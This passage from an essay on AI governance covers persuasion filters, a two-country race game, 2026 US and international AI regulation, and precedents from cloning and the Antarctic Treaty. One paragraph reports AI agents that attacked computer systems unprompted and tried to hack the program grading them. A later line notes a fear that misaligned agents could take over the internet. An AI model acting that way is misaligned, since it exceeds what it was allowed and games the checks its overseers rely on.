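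The typology lists possible outcomes but doesn't show how likely each one is. On the evidence so far, a culture that others cannot resist seems a more distant danger than governments closing their borders to outside ideas. Governments already censor what their citizens read, while the effects of the strongest AI persuaders mostly fade within months. Ramsahoye's remedies for takeover are also severe. He writes that if attack outpaces defence, the system would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. A common authority with that power would have to judge which religions and political movements were spreading too successfully.

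Paul Christiano's proposal in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) would make filters less necessary. It would separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want by thinking, learning and talking, from competition, such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition distorts deliberation because it rewards whatever beliefs help a group win. If two people each had a trustworthy AI to compete for them, they could take their time deciding what they wanted, then tell the AIs how to use the resources the AIs had gained. Christiano sees intent alignment as a step towards this.

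Persuasion is the weak point of the plan, as he admits, because it is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice and Bob learn from talking to each other, but each also has a reason to mislead the other. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but one of them might have turned hostile by the time they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, but the researcher Wei Dai replied in comments on the post that hardly anyone was working on how to define manipulation or enforce such an agreement.

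Dai also doubted that isolated groups would think well. He suggested that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies with them outcompeted others, so communities sheltered from competition might fall into lasting error. He guessed that bad deliberation could destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano put the loss at perhaps 10 per cent from avoidable failures and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Neither guess rests on data, but the disagreement affects whether filters are safe. If communities usually recover from bad ideas, they can safely be left alone, but if Dai is right, isolation is risky even for people who chose it.

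Christiano's largest worry here is that people will use AI to lock in a mistaken view, and he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. For example, the valley might tell its AI to enforce today's beliefs on every later generation and ignore any request to stop. A filter is much less dangerous if the members can vote to remove it.

### Which parts need a common rule

Communities disagree about which ideas are harmful, so a common rule on content would need agreement on values that they lack. A rule about who is speaking would need much less agreement. It could require any AI that addresses people in another community to disclose that it is an AI and who is paying for it. A community can't enforce this alone when the sender's computers and bank accounts are across the border, but the rule could work without every community joining, as long as the largest senders did.

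Disclosure would do little to weaken honest persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but removing the facts and arguments weakened it sharply. A label therefore won't protect anyone from a strong argument, or from a false claim that sounds like one. With a label, though, people can find out whose interests a message serves if they want to know.

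The rule should come with a ban on covert campaigns, because those who pose as locals won't label themselves. The ban would forbid governments and companies to invent neighbours, friends or citizens' groups in other communities. Most communities would hate to be targeted this way, even if they disagree about much else. Enforcing the ban would be harder than agreeing on it, because investigators would have to trace a campaign to its source and the sender's government might protect it. The valley's leaders would also be tempted to blame foreign agents for any dissent at home, so someone other than the accuser should judge the evidence. The ban should not apply to individuals who hide their names from their own authorities, because it would then help the elders find the one person in the valley who is writing to the outside world.

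Filters need a limit that applies everywhere. A community could block anything except basic information about other communities, members' right to leave and how to leave. If a member asked about these, an assistant would have to answer truthfully, regardless of its settings on other subjects. To avoid a single official account, each community could write its own description and former members could add theirs. Some communities would see this as an intrusion, and it is one, but without it nobody could tell whether their members had chosen to stay.

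A common authority could require the few companies involved to publish how they want their models to handle contested questions, and to let communities change the default settings. If it instead ruled on which answer to a family quarrel is neutral, it would only be exporting its own values.

The rest can stay local. A community can ban foreign political advertising, refuse companion chatbots or allow everything. It can also teach its members to be wary, which seems to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that people read before talking with a persuasive AI. A community that wants debate at a human pace could have its filter deliver a foreign chatbot's messages fifty words at a time, with 90-second pauses between them. In the 2026 experiments, the AI at that speed was only as persuasive as a very good debater,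 and communities already have long experience with skilled debaters.

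## The rules of AI development

Border filters, digital inspectors and loyal town hall advisers are all AI systems, and nearly every community will get them from somebody else. Localism is possible only if communities can obtain these systems and the systems do what their users intend. Both conditions depend on how a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build AI. How fast they build it also determines how long everyone has to think about the other questions.

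In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed, because the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being told to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but a community relying on such agents would not have had an intent-aligned assistant.

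Whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has to decide whom it obeys. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the obvious answer is the governing board of the project that built it. If AI soon did more than 99 per cent of the world's work, that board might become something like a world government, and communities would keep their independence only as long as the board allowed it. This scenario requires very fast progress and a single project that stays ahead of its rivals.

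Amodei thinks that slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That time would also let people debate questions about digital minds and galaxies before someone's choices settled them.

### A race between two countries

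More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. An Axios headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called this a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model for such a race, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the race fits that model depends on how dangerous it is to rush.

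Suppose two countries are equally close to building superintelligence, and each can be careful or rush. A country that rushes beats one that is careful. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, so an even chance is worth 60. For simplicity, assume careful development is perfectly safe, while each country that rushes has a chance r of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

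If both are careful, each expects 60. A country that rushes alone expects 100 × (1 − r), and its careful rival expects 20 × (1 − r). If both rush, both have to avoid disaster, so each expects 60 × (1 − r)².

| Danger of rushing (r) | Each, if both are careful | The one that rushes alone | Its careful rival | Each, if both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 16 | 38.4 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
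| 80% | 60 | 20 | 4 | 2.4 |

If each country that rushes has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing raises a country's expected payoff from 60 to 80 if its rival is careful, and from 16 to 38.4 if its rival rushes. Both therefore rush, although both would prefer that neither did. A country that is careful while its rival rushes lowers the chance of disaster from 36 to 20 per cent, but it loses the race and more than halves its own expected payoff.

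At 50 per cent, each country does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to change course if both are careful or if both rush. They need to trust each other, and an agreement to be careful would need little enforcement. At 80 per cent, each country does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If its rival rushes, a careful country can expect 4, compared with 2.4 if it also rushes, though both figures are low.

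The changes come at r = 40 per cent, where 100 × (1 − r) falls below 60, and at about 67 per cent, where 60 × (1 − r)² falls below 20 × (1 − r). Two advisers who put the danger at 5 and 70 per cent would therefore give the same government opposite advice, even if both reasoned correctly. Good evidence that rushing is very dangerous could do more than a treaty to prevent it, if both governments believed the evidence.

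The value of coming second matters as much. If a government expects a victorious rival to crush it, coming second may be worth nothing, and rushing is the best reply to a rushing rival unless disaster is certain. If coming second were worth 80, caution would be the best choice against any rival once r passed about 11 per cent. Forethought therefore suggests that the United States offer China a share of the power and benefits, along with respect for its sovereignty. As with the division of space, a sure share can be worth more than a gamble on everything. But the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to.

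A country with a long enough lead can also be careful even if its rival is not. If it would finish first anyway, rushing only adds danger, and its rival cannot win by rushing either. But the lead has to be longer than the delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Two 90-day waits would take six months, which is most or all of the lead that the best models have over open-weight ones. The leader must also choose to use its lead for safety rather than to pull further ahead.

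Forethought expects cooperation to be easier than a single round suggests, because countries would spy on each other and could respond to cheating. If the 20 per cent row is what each country gets in a year, a country that breaks an agreement gains 20 in the first year, then loses about 22 in every later year because its rival has started rushing too. Keeping the agreement is better if there is at least a 48 per cent chance each year that the game will continue for another. If the rival needs two years to notice the cheating, the required chance rises to 69 per cent, so good inspection makes an agreement easier to keep. But very fast progress might let a cheater win before the next year, which Forethought gives as one of its own reasons for pessimism.

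### Which parts are local

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres almost everywhere, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

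Where to put a data centre is mostly a local question. People living nearby would face many of the drawbacks, and they can weigh those against the taxes it would pay. Some effects reach beyond the town, since neighbouring towns may share a power grid or a river, but a state or region can usually deal with those.

The vote does little for people whose real worry is superintelligence. If one town refuses, the developer can try the next, and the world's computing power hardly changes. Refusals everywhere would slow AI only until developers found the place with the weakest objections, possibly in another country or in orbit. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Michael Parekh (2026) recalls his verdict on the election, that the building boom "bends, it doesn't break".

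The pace of AI development is a shared question because everyone is exposed to what the fastest developer does. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei on this weakest-link problem: "all it takes is the defection of one company".

Governments that agree to limit the pace of AI development also have to agree on what to measure. They could cap the computing power that companies use for research, which is fairly easy to check because chips and power stations are hard to hide. But Forethought warns that better software alone might bring massive gains, which a cap on hardware would not limit. Alternatively, an agency could block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei had suggested both ideas and now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models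 safer. Someone then has to design the tests and decide which results are too dangerous. A community can judge for itself whether a chatbot is suitable for its schools, but a model that can break into computers anywhere needs a threshold that every developer respects.

Whether AI may hold authority over people became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and distinguished AI governing society from AI doing a task such as driving a car.

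Some decisions about using AI in government can also be made locally. If a country lets an AI rule on parking fines, its voters can reverse the decision, and it needn't concern anyone outside. If the country gives an AI control of its army and courts and the power to rewrite its constitution, its voters may never get those powers back, and their children would live under a choice they had no say in. Neighbouring countries would face an army whose commander decides in seconds, and they might feel forced to appoint an AI commander of their own.

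Some communities would sincerely want an AI ruler, as others have wanted kings or priests, and a worldwide ban would override them. A narrower rule would let a community delegate anything it can still take back. Inspectors would have to check that the community really could take it back, which would be difficult if the AI were persuasive enough to ensure that nobody wanted to try.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits would also bind communities that wanted a more capable system and were willing to accept the risk.

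The general idea of keeping people in charge has unusually broad support, at least in America. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together groups that probably disagree on most other issues, including a trade union federation's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies.

### How far governments had got

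By early December 2026, no international agreement limited the pace of AI development. The employees' letter, published in July, stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause or an agreement limiting the pace. The published statement carries 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

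The US government was already controlling some models without a settled law for doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged its capabilities similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

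Amodei wants Congress to go much further. He published five principles for a law on 30 November:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test these models and could block a release or even a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
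- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. An earlier article by Parekh cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. In the race game, a company might choose a short wait for itself while seeking a longer one in law if it feared that being careful alone would put it behind. But the short wait also means that Anthropic gives up little by its commitment.

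Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to serve itself. Critics who want strict rules share some of this suspicion. In September, Karpf (2026) had objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing to govern the speed of a race his own company was winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

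Critics who suspect regulatory capture have some evidence. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than an existing bill and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. The November principles are tougher, since they would let the government stop a training run. A speed limit on the strongest models would also restrict whichever company had them the most. But it would still protect a leader if it stopped rivals from catching up, so the capture charge depends on details that the principles leave open. The charge also has little bearing on whether a slower pace would be safer.

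Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by 4 December, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who tests the models | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None |
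| MONITOR Act | Approval before each release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Amodei worried in September that a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so by his estimate the law could come too late. Stanton also quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes.

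None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September a coalition of campaign groups asked senators for a "strong floor" that states could add to, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Amodei takes the same position, and wants his principles to guide state laws and laws outside the United States too. Because a federal floor sets only a minimum, this part of the debate leaves the case for local rules largely intact.

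International efforts were broader in ambition but weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The two main competitors, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, so the agreement cannot remove either country's reason to rush. Shared alerts could still help by shortening the time that cheating or an accident stays hidden.

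On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said in an announcement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the countries that most need to agree would at least be part of the talks.

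The United States and China have taken one small step together with the White House's move to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. He would like the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

### Rules that already bind outsiders

Governments can make rules for people abroad without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A Californian company that tests a model to comply with the Act will probably sell the same model in Brazil, so Brazilians benefit from a law they had no part in writing.

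This method works best on products. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites critics who object that the Act concentrates its duties on the moment when a product enters the market. A company might use its strongest model only to speed up its own research and never release it, but a limit on the pace of AI development has to cover that kind of use too.

American rules on AI chips apply outside the United States. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule could apply to a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Malaysian company and obeys every Malaysian law. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, and the rule closes that gap. People familiar with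 Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely.

Amodei argues that chip controls let a country slow its own companies without losing its lead. The race game partly supports him, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful even if its rivals are not. But the chip rule doesn't require American companies to use their lead for safety. Controls may also convince China that coming second would be very bad, which would give it more reason to rush and less reason to trust a promise to share.

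The two countries also disagree about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. One US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

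American companies see distillation as something like theft, because it lets others collect much of the benefit of expensive research. For poorer communities, it may be the cheapest way to get a capable model that they control themselves. A follower can close the gap by copying but can't overtake by copying alone, so if Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, a slower American frontier would slow them too. If they don't, a crackdown on distillation will achieve less than the US government hopes. The dispute is partly about who owns a model's outputs, and neither country's law can settle that for the other.

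### Whose values the rules contain

A few rich or powerful states made all these rules, so critics can fairly question whether they are global. The rules look bad by Olson's test, because nearly everyone on Earth has a stake in how companies build superintelligence, while the US Congress answers to only about 4 per cent of the world's people. The proposals often assume the politics of the people who wrote them. Amodei's plan would bring democracies together before approaching authoritarian governments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who propose spreading power over AI among many institutions, acknowledge that their mechanisms assume liberal democracies with market economies.

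Defenders can reply that only a few countries can build the most advanced models, so only those countries have to restrain themselves, and that waiting for everyone's agreement might leave everyone exposed for longer. This is a good argument about what would work, like the point that Monaco's emissions hardly matter to the climate, but it does not show that the countries in charge will choose a level of risk the others would accept.

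A useful test of a rule is whether a government would still accept it if its own country were behind in AI. Waiting periods, incident reports and outside evaluators pass easily, because they bind the leading countries, and a country without an AI industry loses little beyond some delay in getting new medicines and other benefits. American chip licences fail, because American officials would not let Beijing license data centres in Texas. Supporters of the licences argue that the world would be worse off if China won the AI race than if the United States did. Many people outside the United States agree, but the argument is about whose values should prevail, and one country is setting a policy that affects the whole world.

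Europe's market rules are acceptable in principle, since any country may set conditions for selling to its own people. In practice, a country needs a large market to get companies to comply. A company will change its model to keep 450 million European customers, but if Tuvalu made the same demand, the company would stop selling there.

Human control seems the most likely of these principles to win agreement everywhere, but it doesn't specify which humans. A dictator or a single company's board that controlled superintelligence would satisfy Burnham's principle as he has stated it. Addressing Forethought's worry that AI could entrench an autocracy would require a further rule about how power is shared, and governments that refuse to share power at home are unlikely to sign it.

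Forethought notes that some countries outside the leading two have bargaining power while chips limit AI's progress, because essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. In return for continued supply, they could ask for a say over how AI is tested and how fast it is developed. Most countries have neither such factories nor a market that companies fear losing, so a framework negotiated through the United Nations may be their only chance to take part in setting the rules.

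## Ways to settle a shared question with little agreement

A framework that nearly two hundred governments can sign will contain only what all of them accept, which may be very little on questions like digital minds or how to divide outer space. Negotiators can still make progress by forbidding only the worst outcomes, postponing the hardest questions, trading concessions, or starting without reluctant governments. All of these methods have worked at least once, though usually on easier questions than the ones advanced AI raises.

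### Agreeing on what to forbid

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals for life after very advanced AI, notes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. A monk and a stockbroker, for example, want different lives but would both want to avoid a plague. A minimum rule builds on this agreement by prohibiting some acts for everyone and leaving the rest to each community.

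People can accept the same rule for different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each based on their own beliefs. A Catholic may defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because the state should stay out of religion. Rawls thought this would last longer than a truce, which ends when one side becomes strong enough to win.

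The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in the 1990s about incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle a particular case without settling the theory behind it. Three judges can agree that a driver was careless while disagreeing about the purpose of accident law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions, was reached partly in this way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

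Such agreement may be shallower than it looks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people who disagree about what makes life good still agree on health, because health helps with almost any plan. As technology improves, they may be able to pursue their final goals directly. One group might turn its members into beings that feel constant bliss and want nothing, which another group would regard as a kind of death. Both groups could accept a rule against killing and still disagree about whether it had been broken.

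Agreement can also come from pressure. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation ending the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A truce can therefore grow into a real consensus, as Rawls hoped, but this one began when the federal government imposed its values on the Mormons.

### The cloning negotiations

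In 2001 human cloning looked like an ideal subject for a minimum rule. In reproductive cloning, doctors would implant a cloned embryo in a woman's womb so that she gave birth to a genetic copy of someone. In research cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo and destroy it. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) compared thirty countries in *Variations and voids* and found none whose laws or guidelines permitted reproductive cloning. Seventeen did not allow research cloning, and up to thirteen might have allowed it.

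France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois 2017) explains that some governments feared such a treaty would implicitly endorse research cloning, while governments that wanted research cloning could not support a ban that included it. The proposed treaty would have forbidden implanting a cloned embryo but not making one. A government that regards an embryo as a human being would therefore see the treaty as letting scientists create human beings as long as they were never born.

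The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records the negotiations. By the autumn of 2003, 45 countries, including Costa Rica and the United States, backed one draft resolution, and 14, including Belgium, China and Britain, backed another. Costa Rica wanted a ban on all human cloning. That November, Iran proposed on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference that the committee postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with Belgium, China and Britain in favor and Costa Rica and the United States against. The delay suited the countries that allowed cloning research, since their scientists could continue in the meantime.

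The General Assembly returned to the subject a year later, but by then governments had given up on a treaty and were drafting a non-binding declaration. The declaration asked countries to ban all human cloning, inasmuch as it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". In March 2005, 84 of the UN's 191 members voted for it, 34 voted against and 37 abstained.

The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises what delegates said after an earlier vote on the same text. South Korea objected that "human life" means different things in different cultures, and wanted each state to interpret the term itself. Supporters had called the phrase ambiguous, but Britain said it could not in good faith vote for words that others might read as a total ban. Singapore complained that people who wanted to ban medical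 research had hijacked a unanimous concern. Canada and Norway opposed the declaration even though they prohibited every form of cloning at home. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text, and Canada thought the text had strayed into reproductive rights.

The negotiators did the opposite of what Sunstein describes. They agreed on the particular case, that nobody should produce a cloned baby, and disagreed about the dignity of embryos, yet they wrote a declaration about dignity. Leaving the theory out might not have saved the treaty, though, because that works only if everyone accepts the omission as neutral, and the governments that wanted a full ban did not.

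UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, later also failed to reach agreement on human cloning. Its working group recommended a binding treaty in 2008, only more dialogue in 2009, and a treaty again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011, after the outgoing chair of its expert committee said that consensus on a ban would always be impossible because the dispute was about the status of the early embryo. The committee called for a ban again in 2015, but Langlois found that no practical progress had followed.

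The failure to agree on a treaty against human cloning has apparently done little harm so far. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a recent review, reports that a broad international consensus against reproductive cloning remains and that many countries ban it. A single cloned baby would also have little effect on people elsewhere. The lack of a treaty on engineered viruses would be more worrying, because a virus can spread across borders.

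The same objection could block a minimum rule on digital minds. Someone who thinks that all use of digital workers is slavery might see a ban on tormenting them for entertainment as permission for every other use. The rule could include a clause stating that it implies no view about what it does not forbid. Governments used a clause of this kind in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty to set aside their dispute over territorial claims.

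### Freezing the Antarctic claims

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no formal claims. Twelve governments, including both superpowers, then signed a treaty that did not settle who owned the territory.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), sets aside disputes over territorial claims in two ways. First, nothing in the treaty means that a country has given up its claim or changed its position on anyone else's. 360info calls this an "agreement to disagree", since Australia keeps its claim and other countries need not respect it. Second, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new one.

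The second step keeps the postponement fair. If research stations had strengthened a country's claim, each government would have hurried to build more of them, and those that built fastest would have gained from the wait. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the governments that run it send inspectors anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Any of these governments could call a conference to review the treaty after thirty years, but none did when the date arrived in 1991.

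Governments could easily put off deciding who owned Antarctica, because hardly anyone could make money there and nobody had to leave home. The freeze on territorial claims also left the continent with no owner to make decisions. New measures need the approval of every government with a vote, and at a recent annual meeting in Hiroshima, governments failed to agree on how to regulate tourism or on binding protection for emperor penguins, according to The Strategist. About 120,000 tourists travelled to Antarctica in the 2024–25 season.

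Pressure on the Antarctic Treaty may grow as the continent becomes more useful. A later agreement bans mining indefinitely, but from 2048 any government with a vote can ask for a conference to review it. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China, whose main economic interest there is now fishing, may turn to minerals after that date.

Governments could copy the second part of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty for the Moon or the asteroids by agreeing that mining or landing there doesn't count towards ownership. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and thinks few people would object. Such a clause is easiest to pass while interstellar travel still seems absurd.

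A freeze works much less well for digital minds. Governments can declare that a research station creates no rights, but they can't declare that a billion minds don't exist. To keep the question open, they would have to stop communities from creating the minds, which is what one side wants. If they let creation continue, the delay would favour the other side, as it did in the cloning dispute.

### Rules that expire

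Answering a question for a limited time is a less demanding way to postpone it. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AIs. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

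Forethought's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Some countries also set temporary rules on cloning. Israel's 1999 law banned reproductive cloning for five years, so that legislators would have to review the science again.

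A rule that expires after twenty years may not suit digital minds, because it would seem to last 20,000 years to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. Forethought therefore suggests that some rules could expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

An expiry date also gives power to anyone who prefers no rule. Suppose twelve governments must all agree to renew a protection for digital workers, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to agree. The protection then has a 54 per cent chance of being renewed once and a 16 per cent chance of surviving three renewals. If the rule instead continued until all twelve voted to end it, it would be permanent in practice. Letting a majority decide avoids both extremes, but communities would then have to agree on how to count votes.

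### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. People who disagree about which future is best could still agree to postpone irreversible choices.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies a paradox in this plan. Making the world that safe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement, human enhancement and the use of AI, which are the same decisions people were supposed to be reflecting on. For example, an authority that could stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon would need much of the surveillance that Bostrom describes, and communities would have to accept that surveillance before they had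 finished discussing whether they should.

The authority could promise to dissolve itself on a fixed date, but if it were strong enough to prevent every irreversible act, it might also be strong enough to break that promise. If each year there were a 1 per cent chance that people who would never give up power took control of it, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends on how trustworthy the authority is as well as on how much people would learn.

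People might learn a great deal and still disagree. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions. They are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which pleasures are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. Reflection is more likely to correct mistakes about facts, such as whether a certain kind of digital mind can suffer. Correcting them could settle some disputes, though it might start others.

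Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over. Communities that liked the existing arrangements would always find another question to study.

### Bargains

Waiting can make a deal harder to reach. Forethought points out that people who want a comfortable life may accept a small share of the universe early on. Once they are rich and already have that comfort, they may want galaxies for private projects as much as anyone else does.

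In a bargain, each side gives up what it values less, as in moral trade or the division of space by distance. Many countries did this at once in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Coastal states, which wanted control of fish and oil far from their shores, got economic rights out to 200 nautical miles. In return, naval powers got free passage for their ships through narrow straits, many of which would become territorial waters under the new twelve-mile limit.

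The negotiators treated the convention as one package, so that no country could take the parts it liked and reject the others. The United States stayed out, mainly because of the rules on mining the deep seabed, but it follows most of the rest as customary law. It therefore lost less by refusing the package than the negotiators had intended.

Forethought thinks bargains like these are the most likely route to a very good future. If most people cared little about digital minds and treating them better cost little, a minority that cared could pay for it. Two groups might also create something that satisfies both. If one valued only bliss and the other only wisdom, they could fill a galaxy with beings that were both blissful and wise.

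Groups with similar values may find it harder to make a deal than groups with different values. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can easily make a deal with Claudia but has little to offer Bob, because no single act can worship both gods.

### How threats spoil bargains

Suppose Bob hates to see animals suffer and Alice doesn't care. Alice can offer a trade, in which she treats her animals better if Bob pays her. She can also threaten to mistreat many more animals than she has any use for. If that cruelty would be as bad for Bob as losing 40 units of resources, he has a reason to pay her nearly 40 to prevent it. Even if an ordinary trade with her would have been worth 10 to him, he would be better off if he had never met her. Forethought separates threats from trades by whether both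 sides can think the interaction leaves the world no worse. When Alice makes her threat, Bob will think the world is worse because of her, whether he pays or not.

Alice may also carry out her threat, perhaps to show others that she is serious. Suppose 99 per cent of the universe's resources go to good things and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm outweighs the good by 100 to 99. Some moral views give suffering this much more weight than happiness, so on those views a future full of generous bargains could be worse than an empty one.

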